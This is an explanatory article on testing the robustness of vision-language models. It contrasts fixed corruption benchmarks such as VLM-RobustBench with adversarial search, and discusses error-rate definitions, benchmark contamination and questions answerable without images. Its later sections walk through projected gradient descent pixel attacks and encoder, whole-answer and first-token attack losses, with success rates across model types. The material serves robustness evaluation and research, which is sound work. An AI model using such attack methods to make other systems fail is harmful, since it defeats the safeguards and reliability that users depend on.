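# Adversarial probing and passive testing as ways to evaluate the robustness of vision-language models

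## What is the difference between testing a model passively and probing it adversarially?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text as input and produces text. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how VLMs are usually built, in three stages: an encoder turns the image into vectors of numbers, a fusion step combines these with the vectors for the text, and a decoder writes the output. A standard test is visual question answering, in which the model receives a picture and a question about it, and an evaluator compares its answer with a reference answer. Robustness means that the answers stay right when the input changes in ways that should not matter, or when somebody picks the input to cause a mistake.

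In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available VLM, a photograph and asked, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes. When they shifted the photograph two pixels to the left, a change that a person can barely see, the answer became no. It also became no when they left the photograph alone and reworded the question as "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" The model's probability for "yes" moved by large amounts from one small shift to the next, rather than hovering near 50%.

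An evaluator could find this failure by passive testing or by adversarial probing. Passive testing means scoring a model on inputs fixed before the test. She could list a set of shifts, apply all of them to every picture in a dataset, and count the wrong answers. Adversarial probing means using feedback from a model to search for inputs on which it fails. She could try one shift, use the model's answer to choose the next, and continue until the model answers incorrectly. The methods differ only in whether the choice of input depends on the model's answers, not in how strange or difficult the inputs look. For example, a passive test can consist of badly blurred photographs, while a search can find that a model fails on an ordinary question.

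*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) formalizes the idea for agents in simulated worlds, and the same formalization applies to vision-language models without change. In round *t*, the evaluator draws an input from a distribution that may depend on all the earlier rounds, observes whether the model fails, and stops at the first failure. Passive testing is the special case in which the distribution is the same in every round.

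Most existing evaluations are easy to sort by whether the model's answers affect the choice of test inputs. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) is passive because it applies corruptions, which are changes such as blur or resampling that the evaluator chooses without regard to the model's answers. *FuzzingRL* (2026) describes an adversarial search, in which a program adapts its questions to the errors of the model under test. The label "dynamic" is a less reliable guide. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that several "dynamic" evaluations, which generate new test inputs instead of reusing a stored dataset, still work from settings fixed in advance. A generator that writes new questions for every run is still passive if it doesn't use the model's answers to choose them.

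Frozen adversarial sets fall between the two methods. They consist of failures found by a search on one model and kept as a fixed test for others. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes one such set, AdVQA. Annotators worked against a strong question-answering model and wrote questions that it got wrong. A model might correctly count the cats in a picture but fail when asked how many cartoon drawings were on the cat's tie. Collecting those questions was adversarial probing, but giving them to a second model is passive testing because its answers don't change the questions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) uses ready-made adversarial sets in this way to compare several families of models.

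### Three error rates

Reports of robustness often give a single percentage, which could be any of at least three different quantities. Given a list of *k* transformations, such as *k* different shifts, let *e(x, t)* = 1 if the model answers wrongly on image *x* after transformation *t*, and 0 if it answers correctly. Let E be the average over images drawn from a fixed distribution.

The average error is what one gets by picking the transformation at random, here with equal weights:

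$$E_{\text{average}} = \mathrm{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t} e(x,t)\right]$$

The worst-single error comes from finding the one transformation that does most damage overall and applying it to every image:

$$E_{\text{single}} = \max_t \; \mathrm{E}_x\left[e(x,t)\right]$$

The worst-per-image error allows a different choice for each image:

$$E_{\text{per image}} = \mathrm{E}_x\left[\max_t \; e(x,t)\right]$$

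The last two formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average, which is probably why people mix them up. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) defines robustness by the per-image version. *Position* (2024), which deals with defences against several kinds of attack at once, compares the average with the per-image worst case and describes the worst case as more realistic where security matters, because an attacker would keep exploiting whatever works. Universal perturbations are the attacks that correspond to the worst-single error. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studies these single patterns of pixel changes, each of which fools a classifier on a large fraction of all images, and contrasts them with standard perturbations, which an attacker fits to one image.

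The worst-per-image error can never be smaller than the worst-single error. The most damaging transformation overall, *t\**, is one of the candidates for every image, so the worst candidate for each image does at least as much harm as *t\** does, and averaging over images preserves this. The worst-per-image error also cannot exceed *k* times the worst-single error. Every image that counts towards it fails under at least one of the *k* transformations, so it is at most the sum of their separate error rates, none of which is larger than the worst-single error.

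Suppose a model is tested on ten images under five transformations, and each transformation causes an error on exactly one image, a different one each time. The worst-single error is 10%, because each transformation produces one error in ten. The average error is also 10%, because 5 of the 50 altered images fail. But the worst-per-image error is 50%, because five of the ten images fail under at least one transformation. This is the highest it can be with five transformations and an average error of 10%. If all five transformations caused an error on the same image instead, all three rates would be 10%.

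Real models fall somewhere between those extremes. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each picture in a benchmark called NaturalBench. For the model in the butterfly example, about 7% of the altered versions changed the answer, and 36% of the pictures had at least one version that did. If the answer changes had been independent of one another, about 86% of the pictures would have had at least one (1 − 0.93²⁷). If they had always occurred on the same pictures, only 7% would have. So some pictures are fragile under many alterations, and most are stable under all of them.

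*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports figures close to all three measures for one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on the multiple-choice benchmark SEED-Bench. Across all altered images, 7.9% of answers changed. Under the most disruptive of six families of alteration, text written across the picture, 19.2% changed. For 37.6% of the pictures, at least one alteration changed the answer. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as new errors. Among 27,944 shifted images, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Accuracy under shifting therefore fell by only about 0.3 percentage points, although at least one shift changed the answer for nearly 17% of the pictures.

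An older experiment on an image classifier, a model that only assigns a label, shows most clearly how much it matters whether the evaluator can choose the inputs. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. They used the same model and the same range of changes in every test. The classifier labelled 76% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and 63% when each photograph was given one random rotation and shift. Accuracy was 48% when the researchers tried ten random combinations per photograph and counted the worst result, and 31% when they did the same with all 775 combinations on a grid.

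Keeping the worst of ten draws is a borderline case under the definitions above. The evaluator makes the draws without using the model's answers but uses those answers to choose which draw goes into the score, so this is about the simplest kind of search. When the list of possible changes is short, she can test them all and measure the per-image error without a search strategy. Pixel changes are too numerous for that. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 colour values, and if each may move by up to 8 of its 256 levels in either direction, the number of possible altered pictures has roughly 185,000 digits. The evaluator therefore needs a guide for choosing among them, often the model's own gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer.

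### Why search at all

Suppose a model answers *n* randomly drawn questions and gets every one right. If its true failure rate is *p* and the draws are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a clean run 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If a model has no failures in *n* random tests, its failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Drug safety researchers have long relied on the same rule. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, a side effect not seen in a trial of *n* patients may still occur at a rate of up to 3/*n*.

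The image part of SEED-Bench, a VLM benchmark, has about 14,000 questions. A perfect score on it would still leave room for a failure rate of one in 4,700, even if the questions were a random sample of what people will ask, which is not true of any benchmark. By the same rule, an evaluator needs about three million random draws for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability one in a million. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a more extreme case, a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of distinguishing it from a system that never fails.

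A guided search may reach the same failure in a few steps. The best measurements of this speedup come from outside vision-language models. Uesato and colleagues tested simulated humanoid figures that had learned to stand. The typical figure fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, so random testing could run for a large fraction of the number of training episodes without finding a fall. A search that concentrated on starting positions where a fall seemed likely found one after 33 episodes in the median case. On a simulated driving task, the search needed 5 episodes to find a failure, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

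Adversarial probing is more efficient than passive testing only when something guides the search. A record of passes and failures is useless as a guide when nearly every entry is a pass. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed far more often. This assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the failures of the finished agent. Someone probing a VLM usually has a richer signal, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can fall gradually long before the answer changes.

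An adversarial search does not estimate how often a failure occurs in use. It may find a hundred failing inputs whether users meet such inputs every hour or never. *CART* (2026), which describes an adaptive testing system for language models, warns against treating the share of tests its search spent on each kind of risk as that risk's real-world prevalence. Uesato and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating its rate as separate problems, and they show when search results can be used to estimate the rate. If the evaluator knows the probability *p(x)* of meeting an input in use and the probability *q(x)* with which her search picked it, she can weight each result by *p(x)*/*q(x)* to get an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, provided that the search had some chance of picking every input that can fail. The search speeds up this estimate much less than it speeds up finding a failure.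 For the humanoid, a good estimate took 15,000 episodes, 34 times fewer than the 510,000 needed with random sampling, while finding a single fall took roughly 3,100 times fewer.

That correction also works only if the search stays among inputs that occur in ordinary use, as theirs did. It probably can't be applied to an image whose pixels an attacker has tuned one by one. The chance of a camera producing that exact pattern is practically zero, and nobody knows the two probabilities well enough to divide one by the other.

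### How to describe an attack and count its successes

Much of the vocabulary for these searches comes from computer security. Carlini and colleagues trace research on deceiving learned classifiers back to 2004, and they credit two 2013 papers, by Szegedy and colleagues and by Biggio and colleagues, with the adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. For years image classifiers were the main target. Researchers proposed many defences, but others soon showed that most of them did not work, which Carlini and colleagues attribute largely to the difficulty of evaluating security properly. From 2023 onwards, researchers applied the same methods to VLMs, as the survey by Jain and colleagues documents.

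A threat model states what an attacker may change, what they may know, what resources they may use, and what counts as success. Carlini and colleagues consider it part of any claim of robustness, because a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no restrictions could paint over the butterflies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, says that attack success rates are also meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones.

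The attack budget limits what the attacker can do. For pixel changes, it usually includes a bound, ε, on how far any single colour value may move; ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The budget also includes the number of search steps and the number of attempts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort separately from the size of the change, which is useful because two attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in how long they search.

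An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can see only its outputs. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, for example when a company builds a private product around a publicly available image encoder. An attacker without white-box access to the target can build an input against another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target.

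What remains is the counting. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model answers correctly, and those inputs form its clean-correct set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked cases judged to be failures, under a stated threat model and counting rule. The judge may be a person or a model; for short factual answers a comparison with the reference will do. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. If the evaluator attacks only the clean-correct set and counts every other input as wrong from the start, then

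$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count this way in *FusionAudit*. They attacked 18 VLMs on 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other images, with white-box access, ε = 8/255 and 40 search steps. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 82.5% of the unaltered questions correctly, or about 1,238. A standard gradient attack made 41.6% of those answers wrong, about 515, leaving 723 correct out of 1,500, or 48.2%. The table converts the results of the same attack on three of the models, with the last column calculated from the formula.

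| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR on the clean-correct set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.5% | 41.6% | 48.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6% | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 19.8% | 43.1% | 11.3% |

Attack success rate measures how easily an attacker overturns a model's right answers, while robust accuracy measures how many right answers a user would still receive under attack. Qwen3-VL-8B and the much older BLIP2 have about the same attack success rate, but Qwen3-VL-8B answers four times as many questions correctly under attack. Gemma3-12B has the lowest attack success rate of the three, yet its robust accuracy is slightly below Qwen3-VL-8B's because it answered fewer questions correctly before the attack.

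The counting rule can change the result as much as the choice of measure does. Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers count any change of answer as a success, even when the original answer was wrong. Others report several attacks together, and the error under the single worst attack then differs from the error under the worst attack for each image, just as it does with shifts. The strongest single attack that Zhang and colleagues ran on Qwen3-VL-8B made it fail on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. Counting a question as lost when any of their five attacks succeeded raised the figure to 73.1%, and robust accuracy by that count is 22%.

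## What does a fixed robustness benchmark reveal?

Most passive robustness tests for image models follow the design of ImageNet-C, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, and altered them in 15 ways, including blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression. They applied each alteration at five strengths, which makes 75 altered copies of each photograph. The benchmark is meant to measure a classifier's average performance, not its worst case.

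Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If *E(s, c)* is the error rate under corruption *c* at strength *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} E_{\text{model}}(s,c)}{\sum_{s} E_{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}$$

A second version first subtracts each model's error on unaltered images, so it measures only the errors that corruption added. The two versions can give different results. ResNet-50, a later network, had an average corruption error 76.7% of AlexNet's, but most of that advantage came from its better accuracy on unaltered images. The errors that corruption added hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNet networks.

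### How VLM-RobustBench works

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) extends this design to VLMs. It uses 49 image changes. Of these, 42 come in three strengths (mild, medium and severe), and 7, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off. That gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 altered settings. The changes cover blur, noise, weather, compression, geometric distortion, hidden areas, colour, resolution, and additions such as watermarks.

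The researchers applied these changes to 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark that mainly tests visual perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which covers university subjects and has ten options per question. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results come from the nine models that answered directly, while the other two wrote out their reasoning first. Every model also answered each question with the unaltered image and with no image. In total, each model gave about 189,000 answers. The conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini.

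Three formulas turn the answers into scores. The accuracy drop is the loss that a change causes:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{altered}}$$

Visual gain is the accuracy that a model owes to seeing the picture at all:

$$\mathrm{VG} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{clean}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{no image}}$$

Relative corruption error is the share of the visual gain that the change destroys:

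$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%$$

For example, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the images and 40.2% without them, so its visual gain was 48.2 points. The most harmful of the 133 settings cut its accuracy by 26.3 points, to 62.1%, which gives a relative corruption error of 26.3/48.2, or about 55%. The model therefore kept a little less than half of its visual gain. At 100%, a model does no better with the altered images than with no images, and above 100% it does worse.

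### Which changes do the most harm

The table shows the average drop in MMBench accuracy, in percentage points, for the three models that answer directly in each of two families. Upsampling enlarges an image by adding pixels between the existing ones. Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions, and glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels so that the image looks as if it were seen through frosted glass.

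| Change | Qwen3-VL: mild | medium | severe | InternVL3.5: mild | medium | severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Severe upsampling lowered every model's MMBench score more than any other setting did, by as much as 33.9 points (Molmo2-8B). Resampling and geometric changes accounted for 38 of the 58 cases in which a model lost more than ten points on MMBench. Heavy JPEG compression made almost no difference.

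How bad a picture looks to a person poorly predicts how much a model's score will drop. Mild glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while dimming the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. The 1.6 figure is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists a 4.0-point drop from severe dimming for the Qwen3-VL models alone, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.6 over all nine. Even so, mild glass blur lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores more, by 7.0 points.

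Within a single kind of change, accuracy generally falls further as strength increases. On MMBench the rank correlation between strength and accuracy drop averages 0.71. Losses of more than ten points occurred in only 2 of 378 mild cases, compared with 9 medium and 38 severe ones. The exception is glass blur, whose mildest version does the most harm. The researchers' settings for it list only the amount of blur. If the scrambling stays the same at every strength, more blur may smooth over the damage, which would make "mild" the wrong label for the least blurred version.

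Flipping a picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a bigger drop than 39 of the 42 severe changes caused. Inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points and mirroring the picture by 6.9. But some of this loss may not be the models' fault, because the researchers kept the questions and reference answers unchanged. In a mirror image, the object on the left is on the right. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common labels in MMBench's spatial-relation questions are compass directions, since many of the pictures are maps. An upside-down map has north at the bottom, and a colour-inverted photograph of a red car shows a cyan one. A model that correctly described what it saw could lose marks on such questions. Upsampling and glass blur don't change the correct answers in this way, so the drops they cause are stronger evidence against the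 models.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. The worst drops on MMBench for the Qwen3-VL models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters were 26.3, 30.2 and 29.4 points. Larger InternVL3.5 models lost less on average, but three models per family are too few to establish a trend. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen3-VL model had a worst drop of 14.5 points and the smallest one 7.4. However, the largest had gained 17.0 points from the images and the smallest only 7.1, so the largest had more of that gain to lose. Reasoning before answering didn't protect models either. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons first scored 50.0% on unaltered MMMU-Pro questions and lost up to 23.1 points, while the version that answers directly scored 35.2% and lost up to 9.0.

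### What a fixed list makes possible

The random seed was fixed for each image, so every model received the same noisy or distorted copy, and none could score higher by getting easier pictures. Other people can repeat the test on a new model and compare the results directly, which is much harder when an adversarial search has produced different inputs for each model.

Every altered question also has an unaltered twin, so an evaluator can count the individual answers that changed. Mild glass blur turned 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's MMBench answers from right to wrong. The net drop was 8.2 points, so about 2.4% must have gone from wrong to right. If *h* is the harmful share, *g* the helpful share and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the drop is

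$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - (h-g)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of the drop here is about 1.2 points. The drop is nearly seven times that, so chance does not plausibly explain it. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of about 1.7 points. Pairing helps more when a change affects few answers. For the average mild change on MMBench, it reduces the standard error from about 1.5 points to 0.6.

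The same logic applies to comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. Two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the scores are treated as separate samples, but by about 8 points if the models are compared problem by problem.

A fixed list also links each drop to a specific image change. Severe shot noise, the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light, lowered Gemma 3's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen3-VL models' by 5.1. Someone choosing a model for a dim warehouse can use that result directly. But these drops don't explain what goes wrong inside the model. Saxena and colleagues suspect that resampling and distortion disturb the small square patches into which most VLMs divide an image, but they did not test this.

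### What the benchmark's own figures leave uncertain

The standard error of a single accuracy score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that answers 31.5% of 532 questions correctly, that is 2.0 percentage points. The published MMMU-Pro scores seem to come from fewer questions. No whole number of right answers out of 532 rounds to 31.5%, but 102 out of 324 does, and 324 also fits the other eight models' scores. Perhaps the scoring excluded some questions. With 324 questions, the standard error is 2.6 points, and one question is worth 0.3 points.

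This matters for the claim about severity. On MMMU-Pro, the drop failed to grow steadily with strength in 56% of cases. Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals show true model behaviour, not sampling variance, because both the altered images and the answers are deterministic. This doesn't follow because, as Wang explains, giving the same answer every time removes only the randomness in answering, and chance still affects which questions are in the sample. A single question is enough to produce a reversal, so many of the reversals could disappear with a different sample.

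Small samples affect relative corruption error most, because it divides one uncertain number by another. Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, or 23 questions out of 324. Severe upsampling lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, or 24 questions, which is one question more than the gain. The resulting error of 104% would mean that the altered pictures were worse than no pictures, and *VLM-RobustBench* describes such cases as "truly adversarial".

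The same model's average relative corruption error over all 133 settings was −6.8%, meaning that it scored higher on damaged images than on clean ones, on average by about half a point of accuracy, or one to two questions. All 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so if the model was slightly unlucky on the unaltered images, nearly every change would look like an improvement. The measure is much more stable on MMBench, where visual gain averages 46.7 points.

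The "worst-case drop" is the worst-single measure from the previous section, so it can miss many failures. Severe upsampling turned 29.2% of Qwen3-VL-4B's MMBench answers from right to wrong, and severe elastic distortion turned 29.1%. Between 29% and 58% of answers were therefore vulnerable to at least one of the two changes, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The published totals don't include that overlap, and the 131 other settings could add more failures.

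People also chose the list, and a model can fail in ways they didn't think of. The list contains rotation, shear and perspective changes but no plain shift, so it would miss the two-pixel shift that changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer about the butterflies. It would also miss the reworded question, because the researchers altered only images. They also didn't combine changes, although a real photograph may well be dark, tilted and compressed at once.

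A fixed list of distortions can also go out of date. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched LAION, a collection of web images used to train vision models, and easily found pictures with the kinds of blur, noise and compression that ImageNet-C applies. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has seen such pictures before, rather than because it can handle unfamiliar ones. Recent models had similar scores near the top of ImageNet-C, but their scores varied widely on six new, highly artificial distortions. Familiarity may also explain why JPEG compression had little effect on the models in VLM-RobustBench, since the web is full of JPEG files.

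### Leaked questions

Model developers train on data from the web, where benchmarks are freely available. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, measured how much this could matter by deliberately training models on a benchmark. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MMStar rose from 62% to 99% after three passes through the questions. They then generated similar pictures in which a different option was correct, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. The original model scored 78% on these, and the model trained on MMStar scored 56%.

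Leakage of test data into training could distort a corruption test. It raises clean accuracy, and it may also let a model answer from memory when blur or noise would cause a model that relies on the image to fail. This second effect would make a contaminated model look robust. Changing the right answer exposes memorization, but corruption benchmarks are designed to keep the right answer the same.

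There is weak evidence of leakage for MMBench itself. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence on the original questions with its confidence on paraphrases, on the theory that a model is more confident about wording it has seen before. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence was 0.012 higher on the originals. For newly generated questions about recently collected pictures, the difference was 0.006. Both differences are statistically significant, but about half of the effect appears on the new questions, where memorization is an unlikely cause. Liu and colleagues treat the result as an indirect signal of leakage, not as proof.

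One remedy is to replace the questions regularly, although the refreshed benchmark is still a passive test. Liu and colleagues' automated system produced 5,900 new questions in an hour or two for about $30, and about 96% of the answers were correct in a manual check.

### Questions that need no picture

Blurring an image does not affect a model that ignores it, so questions that a model can answer from the text alone make a corruption test look easier than it is. In VLM-RobustBench, images raised the nine models' scores on MMMU-Pro by an average of only 11.9 points, about a quarter of the gain on MMBench. Damage to the images could therefore change only a small part of the MMMU-Pro score.

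Many benchmarks contain questions that models can answer without the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images and sampled eight answers per model for each question. They removed 40.7% of the questions because the models were right too often, with a cutoff of 50% for most questions and 80% for yes-or-no ones. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, text-only accuracy was 51.2%. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a similar figure, 52.3%, for GPT-4o on MMMU's multiple-choice questions. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered between 49% and 60% of 960 questions correctly without the image, and between 57% and 94% with it.

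Some of the more dramatic figures need a correction for guessing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models without the image on 1,730 four-option questions from MMMU-Pro, and at least one model was right on 75.3% of them. But if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58% of such questions (1 − 0.75³). The individual results are more informative. GPT-5.1 alone answered 48% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also counts a question as correct if any of five models gets it right, which gives 46.1% over ten domains. More usefully, it finds that the accuracy gained from the image ranges from 1 to 77 points across domains, so an overall average is a poor guide to any particular domain.

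Visual gain also depends on how the evaluator removes the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored higher when they left the image out without comment than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without that notice, models often described a picture that did not exist and reasoned from it. An evaluator who announces that the image is missing would therefore measure a larger visual gain, and a smaller relative corruption error, for the same model.

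Designers of fixed tests can avoid most of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a benchmark of 522 visual tasks. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra solved only 4 tasks on all three attempts. It solved 67 at least once, about as many as lucky guesses on two-choice questions would produce. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes that, before release, designers train a text-only model on part of the test and see how well it answers the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, this training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points, which revealed patterns in the questions that gave answers away. After the designers used this method to prune the test, a model fine-tuned for it scored 32.0 without the images, down from 44.7.

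## How does an attack search for an image that changes the answer?

The noise in a fixed benchmark moves each colour value up or down at random. A pixel attack makes similar, often smaller changes, but it uses the model's gradients to choose the direction of each change, so that the changes add up instead of cancelling out. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as a general test of image classifiers, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard attack for evaluating defences.

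### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The evaluator needs a picture, a question, the correct answer and white-box access to the model. She also needs a graded measure of how close the model is to failing, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a one-word answer about a picture *x*, it is

$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid x, \text{question})$$

If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. The search raises this number through many small changes:

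1. Start from the original picture, or from a random picture inside the attack budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives one number per colour value, which shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how fast.
3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget: if a value is now more than ε away from the original, return it to the nearest allowed value.
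5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, then ask the model the question about the altered picture.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t)\right)\right)$$

Under the common budget of ε = 8/255, each pixel's red, green and blue values can move by up to about 3% of their full range. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attack can move it anywhere between 112 and 128. Four upward steps of 2 would take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection would put it back to 128.

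Such small changes can matter because a picture has so many values. Near the original picture, the loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i \delta_i \, g_i$$

where δᵢ is the change to colour value *i* and *g*ᵢ is its gradient. The sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε with the same sign as *g*ᵢ, and the loss then rises by ε Σ|*g*ᵢ|. With random noise of the same size, about half of the terms are negative, and the sum is typically only about ε√(Σ*g*ᵢ²). If all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels had gradients of equal size, the attack would move the loss √150,528 times as far as the noise, or about 388 times. Real gradients are uneven, which makes the ratio smaller. Still, this is the main reason why a model can tolerate visible noise and fail on a change that nobody can see. The approximation holds only for small changes, so PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

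The search might get stuck at a poor solution, since the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested for this on a small collection of handwritten digits and another of tiny photographs. They ran the search from many random starting points, as many as 100,000 for some pictures. The loss rose quickly and then levelled off. The final losses for each picture were similar, although the altered pictures were far apart from one another. They concluded that other methods based on gradients were unlikely to do much better, but accepted that isolated pictures with much higher losses might exist.

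A successful attack finds an image that makes the model fail, and anyone can confirm the failure by giving the model that image again. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that no such image exists, because the search may have missed it. The attack success rate (ASR) from any search is therefore a lower bound on the share of questions on which the model can fail within the given budget.

### What should the attack aim at?

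A classifier gives one label, so the choice of loss for an attack is fairly obvious. A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an attack can aim at the image encoder or at different parts of the answer. In FusionAudit, the October 2026 test of 18 open-weight models described earlier, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with three different aims, all using the same budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. They used 500 questions each from ChartQA (charts), DocVQA (document pages) and MME (yes-or-no questions, here mostly about artworks).

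The encoder attack makes the encoder's output for the altered picture as different as possible from its output for the original. If *h* is the encoder's output and δ the change to the picture, the search minimizes

$$\cos\left(h(x+\delta),\, h(x)\right)$$

It uses neither the question nor the answer. The whole-answer attack instead makes the entire correct answer less likely. If the tokens of the correct answer are *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it maximizes

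$$-\sum_t \log p\left(y_t \mid x+\delta,\ \text{question},\ y_1 \ldots y_{t-1}\right)$$

The first-token attack concentrates on one position. Suppose that the right answer to a question about a chart is "about 40 million" and that the evaluator has chosen "about 70 million" as the wrong one. Both begin with "about", and they diverge at the number. The whole-answer attack also makes "about" and "million" less likely, although neither word decides whether the answer is right. The first-token attack only raises the probability of the wrong token, *y*⁻, compared with that of the right one, *y*⁺, at the position *t\** where the two answers first differ:

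$$\log p\left(y^-_{t^*}\right) - \log p\left(y^+_{t^*}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into three groups by how pictures enter the language model. In projection models, a small connecting network feeds the output of a mostly unchanged encoder into a language model. Shallow-fusion models are trained jointly on pictures and text at large scale, but the visual information enters only once, at the start. In deep-fusion models, the visual information enters again at several layers, or pictures and text share the same layers throughout. The table shows the average ASR in each group, as a percentage of the questions the model answered correctly before the attack.

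| Pixel attack | Projection (4 models) | Shallow fusion (7) | Deep fusion (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 45.2 | 40.7 | 16.5 |
| Whole answer | 69.0 | 54.2 | 39.8 |
| First differing token | 88.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |

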